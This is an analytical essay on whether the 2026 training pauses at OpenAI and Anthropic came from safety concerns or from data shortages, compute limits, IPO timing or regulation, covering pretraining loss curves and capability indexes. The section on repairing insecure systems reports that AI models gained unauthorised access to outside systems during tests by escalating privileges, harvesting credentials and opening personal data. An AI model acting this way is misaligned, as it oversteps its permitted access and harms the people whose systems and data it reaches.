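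If tasks are running short, the shortage is probably uneven. In mathematics and programming, models can help write new problems and software can check the answers. In legal work, management or long research projects, an expert may need hours to judge a result, and a model trained on a simple automatic score can learn to cheat. A lab might have more coding tasks than it can use but too few reliable tasks for the work it most wants to automate. When OpenAI and Anthropic described their 2026 stops, neither said how many reliable tasks it had left or how quickly its models were using them up.

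## What the labs' pretraining figures show

Progress in pretraining at OpenAI had already slowed about two years before the pauses, and observers at the time mostly blamed data and engineering, not safety. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, partly because the supply of good text was dwindling. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told the NeurIPS research conference that AI had reached "peak data", because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

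The pretraining slowdown is the best precedent for the data-shortage explanation because well-placed people named a lack of text as a cause. But outsiders could not tell how large it was until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December.

### What OpenAI measured

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, and he released OpenAI's figures for 13 models as a first step. OpenAI tested the base version of each model, from before reinforcement learning (RL), on the same held-out text from its own code.

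Private code makes a good test because it is not on the public web. OpenAI was also using this test before 2026, so it did not invent it to make that year's results look good. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, the GPT-4.5 team relied on loss more than on benchmark scores and measured it on held-out internal code.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. For each token, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values over all tokens. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and the next 25%, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04.

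The right-hand column of the table converts each loss into a probability. A model that gave every correct token that probability would have that loss.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| A model that produced major mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

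All the losses are approximate. The first two and the last appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other three in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply.

### Why pretraining stalled after GPT-4

Most of the improvement before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released within a few months of each other, when the loss fell by 0.08. It fell by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was still close to GPT-4, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The reports of late 2024 were therefore right that pretraining had slowed, at least at OpenAI.

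GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4, but not by as much as its size would suggest. Outsiders commonly estimated that it had used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Under the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the corrected constants, that increase removes about a third of the avoidable loss, which is the loss above the floor that even a perfect model would have. Nobody has published the floor for OpenAI's code. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, the law predicts a loss of 0.74 to 0.81 for GPT-4.5, but its actual loss was 0.876. The prediction is rough because the constants come from small models trained on web text, but the shortfall is large.

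Data was probably one of the causes. In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team told Sam Altman that compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but that some kinds of data had since become a tighter limit. They also described many engineering problems, including one software bug that caused several seemingly unrelated faults.

Product choices also played a part. GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4 but was much cheaper to run. A company that uses improvements in its methods to lower costs rather than loss will have a flat loss curve.

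In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) says it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. This seems to conflict with what outsiders believed at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) counted GPT-5 among several training runs "much bigger than GPT-4". The two claims could both be right if most of the extra compute for GPT-5 went into reinforcement learning, which does not change the pretraining loss.

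AI performance kept improving even when pretraining had nearly stalled at OpenAI. OpenAI's o3 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. Greenblatt looked at the length of software tasks that the best models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, and in 2025 it was doubling about every 135 days. He called this somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

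### The break in early 2026

METR, which tests frontier models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, plotted by release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss fell more in the nine months from February to November than in the previous three years.

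The factor of seven is uncertain. The Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Most of the earlier fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a trend line starting at GPT-4 would be almost flat and would make the break look sharper. On any of these fits, the loss was falling much faster in 2026 than before.

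METR's fit also leaves out an unreleased internal model that appears on OpenAI's chart with a lower loss than any released model. Including it would still not support the idea of a plateau.

#### What could make the loss fall seven times faster

Cotra and Denain point out that, under standard scaling laws, steadily growing compute alone would lead to a slowdown. If compute grows fourfold a year, as it has been, the remaining avoidable loss falls by about 22% each year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last.

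A faster fall in loss requires a jump in compute, a jump in how well the lab uses it, or both. The table uses the same law to estimate roughly how many times GPT-5.2's compute a developer would need to reduce loss from 0.90 to 0.76 with unchanged methods.

| Assumed floor for the loss | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 times as much |
| 0.5 | 11 times as much |
| 0.6 | 34 times as much |

Better methods would reduce these figures. If a new technique made each operation as effective as three are now, the figure in the middle row would fall from 11 to a little under 4.

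AI itself may be one source of better methods. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to them. If AI research assistants had already begun to speed up this work in early 2026, one would expect to see a bend in the curve.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up by fixing the problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining, applying two years of research, and training on chips it had acquired in the meantime but not used for a larger pretraining run. As evidence, gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but considers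 it the leading hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

The arithmetic supports gw. If OpenAI missed two years in which compute grew fourfold a year, it had a sixteenfold increase to catch up on, which is in the middle of the table's range. It would also have had two years of better methods to adopt. Catching up can therefore explain the whole fall without any contribution from AI researchers, though this doesn't show that they contributed nothing.

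The two explanations imply different results for 2027. If OpenAI is catching up on a backlog, the loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is used up, even if the company has plenty of text. If AI is speeding up the research, the loss should keep falling at least as fast. A slowdown in 2027 would therefore not be good evidence of a text shortage.

#### What OpenAI was training when the pauses began

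METR's chart uses release dates, but pretraining ends some time before release. The fall therefore happened somewhat earlier than the chart shows, which matters for pauses that began in July.

gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, or an unreleased model built on the same pretraining, and that OpenAI's largest pretraining runs take three to four months. If so, OpenAI did that pretraining at some point between March and September. This was probably the most productive pretraining in the company's history, and it overlapped with or immediately preceded the first pauses. A lab that had just reached a plateau might have welcomed an excuse to stop in July. OpenAI had not reached one.

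### Whether the break could be an artefact

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve results from how the company measured it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as doubtful but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small.

The sample's small size is probably not the main problem. OpenAI used the same text for all the models, so an unusually easy or difficult file could shift the whole curve up or down but would be unlikely to produce a steep fall that starts in 2026. A small sample might still favour newer models by chance if it contains something they have learned, such as a programming style that has become common.

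A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could be more serious. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the figures may not correct for it. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 250 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.90 per token, or 225 in total. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 225 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 225, but its loss per token is 1.00, which makes it look worse.

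An uncorrected tokenizer change could therefore have hidden some real progress after GPT-4 and could account for part of GPT-4.5's shortfall. If so, progress in the slow years was faster than it appears, and the break in 2026 is less sharp. But the new tokenizer came in 2024, so it can't explain why the loss fell from about 0.90 to 0.76 among later models, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

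#### Code and ordinary text

OpenAI measured only code, and this is the most relevant reason to doubt its figures as evidence about a data shortage. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so their loss on code could fall even if they had hardly improved at predicting anything else. Raschka lists getting the amount of code in the training mix right among the unglamorous work that still brings gains.

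Code is also one of the easiest kinds of text to replace with synthetic data, so a lab that had run out of good prose could still lower its loss on code for some time. Code, which OpenAI chose, is therefore among the kinds of text least likely to reveal a shortage.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested how much measuring loss on code matters, using open-weight models. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on three collections of text newer than the models' training data: web pages, code, and miscellaneous data. He corrected for differences between tokenizers. Models that did well on one collection generally did well on the others, so he concludes that measuring on code does not matter much.

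This makes it likely that OpenAI's models also improved on ordinary text in 2026. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the correlation comes from other companies' models, and those companies may have kept a steadier balance between code and prose than OpenAI did. If OpenAI shifted its mix sharply towards code in one year, it could be an exception. OpenAI could answer this objection by publishing the same 13 models' losses on a fixed sample of recent web text.

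### Anthropic's curve

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's pretraining loss, which also fell over time. Each company measured its models on its own code, so we cannot tell which has the lower loss. As oaoage explains, only the slopes are comparable.

According to Techkoll, METR extended its earlier analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

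Anthropic's continued progress in 2024 is the best evidence on how much of OpenAI's slow period was due to data. Both companies had access to roughly the same public web, so if good text had run out, Anthropic should have stalled too. Its progress suggests that OpenAI's problem lay mostly in its own engineering, methods or choice of products. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic had started out training on less text than OpenAI, because it would then have had more left to use.

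OpenAI's recovery is also evidence that the supply of data does not set a fixed limit on pretraining. At 3% growth a year, the web held less than 10% more text in early 2026 than when GPT-4 came out, so new writing cannot explain why the loss started falling again. If a lack of data was holding OpenAI back in 2024, the company found a way round it, for example by generating text or making better use of what it had.

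Anthropic's own curve is more relevant than OpenAI's to its decision to postpone pretraining from November to January. The company's pretraining loss had been falling until then, probably faster than in earlier years. Nothing in the curve suggests that Anthropic delayed its next model because the last one had disappointed. But the curve covers only models already trained, and Anthropic would have based any worry about a shortage of text on what it expected from the next run.

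### Why the capability indexes show no break

METR compared OpenAI's loss with two indexes that each combine many test results into one score. These are Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own MCI, which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Techkoll reports that neither index started rising faster in February 2026, as one might expect it to if base models began improving several times faster then.

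The indexes kept rising at about the same rate, so they don't support a plateau in 2026 any more than the loss does. Their steady rise matters because a sceptic could argue from this that the fall in loss was not real progress.

Three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this in a short note on 5 December. METR describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. The researchers think that models differ both in how good the base model is and in how well the model uses extra output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before it answers. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so improvement in either respect can raise the score. Over time, OpenAI's progress has come from different mixtures of the two.

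This could hide a break. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best models gain 16.6 points a year on the ECI. Suppose that better base models contributed 1 point in 2025 and better use of reasoning contributed 15.6, and that in 2026 they contributed 9 and 7.6. The index would rise by 16.6 points in both years, so the line would be straight even though pretraining contributed nine times as much in 2026. These shares are invented, and METR has not published such a breakdown.

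#### Evidence for the hypothesis

Good evidence supports the first part of the hypothesis, that capability can rise with hardly any change in loss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, a capability index. oaoage reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149 on the same index, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss.

Ivanov estimated the size of the effect for open-weight models by fitting a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. So roughly half of the progress in these models came from something besides better pretraining, though Ivanov is unsure whether that holds at the leading closed labs.

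An earlier speed-up fits the second part, about output tokens. Epoch AI found that capabilities on three of the four measures it examined began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared and labs started to focus more on RL. It suggests that the fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, may have shown no acceleration because the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A model that is good at using more time and tokens would have little chance to benefit there. If METR is right, a test with similar restrictions should show a clearer break in 2026 than the ECI does, since a better base model helps even when the model cannot reason for long.

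#### Anthropic's faster development

METR has separately assessed Anthropic's rate of progress. Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Many people took this as a sign that AI coding agents were speeding up the work. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's scores on the ECI started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. The rise in Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have been getting the same one-off benefit from large-scale RL, only later.

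This resembles gw's account of OpenAI's pretraining, since in both cases a company catches up on something it had been slow to do. Neither account depends on AI improving itself, and both are inconsistent with a plateau in 2026, but they suggest that part of that year's rapid progress was temporary.

### How a shortage could remain hidden

A falling loss does not show that a lab has plenty of text. According to the loss law, a lab with no new text would still get about nine-tenths of the usual improvement from its first tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's loss could therefore have fallen almost as fast in 2026 even if the company was already short of text.

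The shortage would show only in a comparison of the loss with the compute used to reach it. Suppose the loss floor is 0.5 and two labs each cut their loss from 0.90 to 0.76. By the table above, a lab with enough text needs about 11 times the compute to do this. If one of the labs needed 30 times, something was making its compute less productive, and a lack of good text would be an obvious possible cause. However, OpenAI plotted its figures against dates, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

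A rough estimate of the text needed also allows for a future shortage. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, sixteen times the compute requires four times the text. Starting from the 13 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues inferred for GPT-4, that is 52 trillion tokens, a little less than the 60 trillion to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable public text that their figures imply. Another sixteenfold increase in compute would require 208 trillion tokens, which a lab could reach only by repeating its text two or three times, generating more, or using private sources. If compute grows fourfold per year, that second increase would take two years.

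So OpenAI could have made the progress of 2026 with ordinary public text and still expect difficulty by 2028.

Pachocki does not appear to expect difficulty soon. He writes that further transformative capabilities should follow as models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months. He has an interest in sounding confident, but he also took a risk by publishing the forecast, because an imminent data shortage would soon have proved him wrong.

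#### The cost of waiting in 2026

A company also gives up more progress by pausing when its models are improving faster. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, loss falls by about 0.018 in six weeks, as much as in ten months at the earlier rate. If OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September included pretraining, the company gave up about as much improvement as it would have made in two and a half months at the earlier rate.

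These figures overstate how much a pause sets a lab back, since research continues during it. Even so, a delay to pretraining would have set OpenAI back only a little in 2024 and considerably more in 2026. A company that wanted to hide a lack of progress behind a safety pause would have lost less by pausing in 2024.

#### What the companies left out

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose which figures to release. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", which suggests that publishing them put the company at some disadvantage. But a steep loss curve also makes a company look strong and its pauses look generous. A lab whose loss had levelled off would have had much less reason to publish.

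Even an independent assessment can leave out much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's published findings, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

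Rivals would find it useful to know the size of a lab's text stock, how many times it repeats its data, and what it forecasts for the next run. A lab could therefore withhold this information whether or not it was running short of text.

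## Other reasons to slow down

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic proved that they had all the training text they could use, that would not show that they had paused for safety. The Conversation's own article named other possible motives. The day after OpenAI announced its August measures, Siegler (2026) predicted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that cynics would suspect the labs of shutting out competitors, reining in spending before going public, or running out of computing capacity. Siegler also thought the labs might be afraid of losing control of their models.

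A company can benefit from a pause that it made for other reasons. A restaurant that closes for a week because of a gas leak saves a week's wages, but the owner would have closed anyway. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was surely sincere in making his September proposals, even though they "would be good for his business over the long-term", as Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*.

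As with a data shortage, the test is whether the company would have stopped anyway, and usually only insiders know that. Outsiders can still check whether the motive fits the dates of the pause and the kind of work that stopped.

### A shortage of computing capacity

A lab divides its chips among training, running experiments and serving customers. If a new model is more popular than expected, the quickest way to serve its users may be to take chips from training. Progress then slows, and the lab has a reason to call this a safety pause, because that is more flattering than admitting it planned badly.

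This seems to fit OpenAI's actions in September. By the 11th, it had closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers because of demand for Astra. In the same week, Siddiqui reported, Altman told employees that OpenAI might arrange a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs. OpenAI kept open its cheaper plans and its API, the service through which outside developers use its models.

However, the surge in demand came too late to explain OpenAI's earlier stops, which were in July and August. The surge followed Astra's release on 3 September. OpenAI could have been freeing chips for the launch, but the two-week RL pause was probably over by 18 August, too early to help. The hold on the largest planned RL run fits this explanation better because it had no end date. If it lasted into September, it kept a very large job from competing with Astra's users for chips.

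OpenAI had reason enough to pause again on 20 September, because one of its models had just reached the internet. It could also have used the spare chips to meet growing demand, but eleven days of extra capacity would not have helped much.

OpenAI's safety measures also use computing capacity. It put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20%, so if a job is halted for two weeks, ten weeks of monitoring after it resumes use as much capacity as the halt freed. A company whose real problem was a lack of chips would have had little reason to add the monitoring.

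Anthropic has had capacity problems too. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company told investors it had underestimated how much compute it would need. Postponing pretraining from November to January may have helped Anthropic by freeing a large block of chips for customers, but its past underestimate doesn't show that it was short of chips in November.

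### The cost of training and the cost of stopping

*Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes an interview in which Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called training "a really big upfront cost". Anthropic spends the money months before the model earns any, so a company about to show its accounts to investors might be tempted to postpone a run. Anthropic's delay moves a pretraining run from the last quarter of 2026 into 2027. The results for that quarter will probably be the first full set it publishes as a listed company.

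A delay saves little, however, if the company has already promised to pay for the chips. Mills reported that in October Anthropic disclosed computing commitments of $750 billion, and that some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Leaving chips idle under such an agreement wastes money, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep training.

Anthropic also did not urgently need to save cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the form that US companies must file before first selling shares, puts the company's cash at $131 billion. Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. Its commitments are nearly six times its cash, but they put pressure on the company to keep growing, which a late model would not help it do.

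Anthropic says it could lose its position if it slows down. It told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also thinks the filing confirmed that Anthropic would take only the first step of Amodei's plan on its own. A month later, the delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait went somewhat further than that step.

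OpenAI, which reported costly delays in August, has described the cost in more general terms. In September, Altman defended OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a nonprofit shares control of the business. He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an estimate in dollars. Both have an interest in making the cost sound large, although Anthropic also had a legal duty to tell investors what could go wrong.

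### The share offerings

Both companies were considering an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, during the months when they paused. Suspicion of the pauses grew partly because of this timing.

| Date in 2026 | Share offerings | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft filing | |
| 5 June | | Anthropic suggests that the world should have the option of a pause |
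| Late June | OpenAI reportedly leans towards postponing its IPO to 2027 | |
| July and August | | Both companies stop some RL |
| 11–12 September | Altman rules out an IPO in 2026 | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 20 September | | OpenAI's second pause begins |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing becomes public | |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading | |
| 30 November | | Amodei announces the delay to pretraining |

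A pause could lower a company's value by delaying its next product. It could also raise that value if investors thought the pause made an expensive accident less likely, or took it as a sign that the models were extraordinarily powerful. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to balance its shareholders' interests against developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less for that reason.

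There is weak market evidence that talk of a slowdown lowers valuations. Global markets dipped on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, and Olson attributes the dip to the proposed slowdown. Olson also wrote that week that many people expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. In November, Anthropic raised just over $81 billion at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Talk of slowing down may have contributed to the difference, but Anthropic's revenue growth had also slowed in the third quarter.

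Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed their first day at $97.17 (DMNews, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”*, 2026). Amodei announced the delay to pretraining eleven days later, so the rise is a poor guide to how investors would value such a delay. If Anthropic had wanted to use the delay to raise the offer price, it would have announced the delay before the sale. The timing fits better with Anthropic expecting the news to lower the price, since each 1% drop would have cost it about $0.8 billion. But if Anthropic decided on the delay only after the sale, we can't infer its motives from the timing.

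#### OpenAI's postponed offering

Altman told Fortune on 11 September that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, also reported that markets were not the cause. However, Ma points out that the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards the same postponement. A top consideration then was SpaceX's IPO, after which its shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled.

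The June report came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so safety may have become a further reason for a postponement that was already likely. Altman could then have been sincere in September even if OpenAI would have postponed the offering without safety concerns. The same could be true of a pause in training, but there is no comparable report of an earlier plan to pause for other reasons.

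Dave Karpf treats Anthropic's decision to go ahead with its IPO as a test of its priorities. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did better than Anthropic on that test, yet Karpf considers Altman less sincere than Amodei. Postponing an IPO seems to be weak evidence of concern for safety, because a company may have good financial reasons to wait. Going ahead is somewhat better evidence that commercial aims matter, although a company could also raise money to do safety work on the best models. Anthropic gives roughly that justification for competing at all.

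### Regulation and the lead over rivals

A lab might also pause to influence legislators. If companies appear able to restrain themselves, strict laws may seem less necessary. In August, as Siegler noted, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, so the labs had a reason to look responsible. But both labs later asked for new legal duties. OpenAI proposed that developers be required to document the safety of frontier RL runs before continuing them, and Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. A company can support a mild law to avoid a strict one, but a mandatory wait of that length would not be especially mild.

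David Sacks suspects the labs of wanting too much regulation. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. He says the company uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open-source models as competitors. Sacks expects AI models to queue for approval, as Americans often do for driving licences at the DMV, while China adopts no such constraints.

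Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to publish their safety protocols only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

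These exemptions protect startups better than they protect medium-sized rivals. Suppose a stricter law cost every company above the threshold $50 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of about $65 billion in August, would spend less than 0.1%. So Sacks is right that a rule can favour the largest companies even if it exempts the smallest.

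The effect on Chinese developers could be larger. Olson doubts that China would join a voluntary slowdown, so an attempt to control AI could lead to restrictions on Chinese models in the United States. Chinese startups make most of the best open models, and some American companies use them to save money and avoid depending on the frontier labs. Restrictions would send some of those customers back to OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not either company wanted that.

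Kahn accepts that large companies can comply with rules more easily but doubts that the rules destroy competition. San Francisco, for example, regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Anthropic is also not obviously well placed to capture a federal regulator. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic was still fighting the government in court when it filed to go public.

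Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, like Karpf, have objected that a joint slowdown could keep the leading labs ahead. Protecting a lead could be a motive for endorsing a joint slowdown, but it cannot explain the four stops of 2026. In each, one company stopped some of its own work while its rivals were free to continue, which tends to reduce a lead. A company might accept a smaller lead to make its call for a joint slowdown more believable, particularly after Sacks had dared the labs to go first. Anthropic's November delay fits this motive best because it came after the dare and accompanied a legislative plan.

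#### Karpf's case against self-regulation

Karpf objects that even well-meaning executives will design rules that suit their own companies and revise them when they become inconvenient. He notes that Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing it already does, a requirement that would cost it less than its competitors. He would rather have existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

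Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills earned a fifth of that, he expects they would eventually apply to work for the company they were checking. If they earned as much as the staff, the money would have to come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

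Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can align for a while, as they did in the summer of 2026, when both gave Anthropic a reason to repair its systems. Karpf therefore goes too far when he writes in his newsletter that they "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

### Repairing insecure systems

Any company would want to stop software that was breaking into other organisations' computers, even if it had never thought about the risks of advanced AI. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information.

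The companies also have a strong financial reason to prevent such accidents. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies over losing control of their models. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. A company that can't insure against an accident bears more of the loss itself, so it gains more by stopping to repair a fault.

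Ordinary business reasons could therefore explain much of why the three stops that followed incidents happened. The repairs protect the public equally well whatever the company's motive. The motive matters more for predicting how long a stop will last, because the company's own expected losses can be small while the danger to everyone else is still large.

Other measures are harder to explain as repairs. OpenAI paused its largest RL run until it had more evidence of alignment, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model's behaviour did not meet its standards. But better alignment also makes a better product, since customers don't want an agent that ignores restrictions. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the hardest to explain because it neither fixes a fault nor attracts customers. It could still help Anthropic politically, since Amodei wants to make a longer wait compulsory.

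### Danger as advertising

A developer that calls its model dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. On 7 August, OpenAI warned that Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems without human help. Five weeks later, OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could handle. The warning may have attracted some customers, but they could also judge the model by using it. Mowshowitz counts Astra's quality among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter.

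The companies' other announcements were poor advertising. Announcing that a model can break into Hugging Face may make the model sound impressive, but it also makes the company sound careless for failing to keep it off the internet. Anthropic also disclosed its summer pause only after most of its RL had resumed, which would be an odd way to seek attention. Warnings are politically risky as well. Baker blames Amodei for the public's poor opinion of AI, which has added to opposition to new data centres. Amodei attributes that opinion to a crisis of trust, and concedes that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises.

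Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test of whether the company thinks talk of danger sells shares, because investors are the people a company most wants to impress before an IPO. According to Nolan, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is extraordinary compared with other companies' filings. But Mowshowitz, comparing it with Anthropic's other statements, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. This suggests that Anthropic did not expect emphasizing danger to help sell its shares.

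A company can also slow down to advertise its virtue. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks that Anthropic used safety as marketing for years. In February, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, she said that it was dropping the "veneer of safety" from its marketing to show that it was "open for business", according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. If she is right, Anthropic thought at the time that a reputation for restraint no longer helped it. Its later pauses could then be marketing only if it changed its mind again within months, which the summer's break-ins might have given it a reason to do.

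#### The statement against Anthropic

The accusation that safety is branding reached a wide audience on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say the company uses its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public, but has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

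More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, as saying that coalition members "disagree on almost everything". The range of signatories makes the statement a striking sign of distrust, but weaker evidence for any particular motive. Some want much stricter rules for AI and others want hardly any, so they may object to opposite things in Anthropic's lobbying. The Center itself accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

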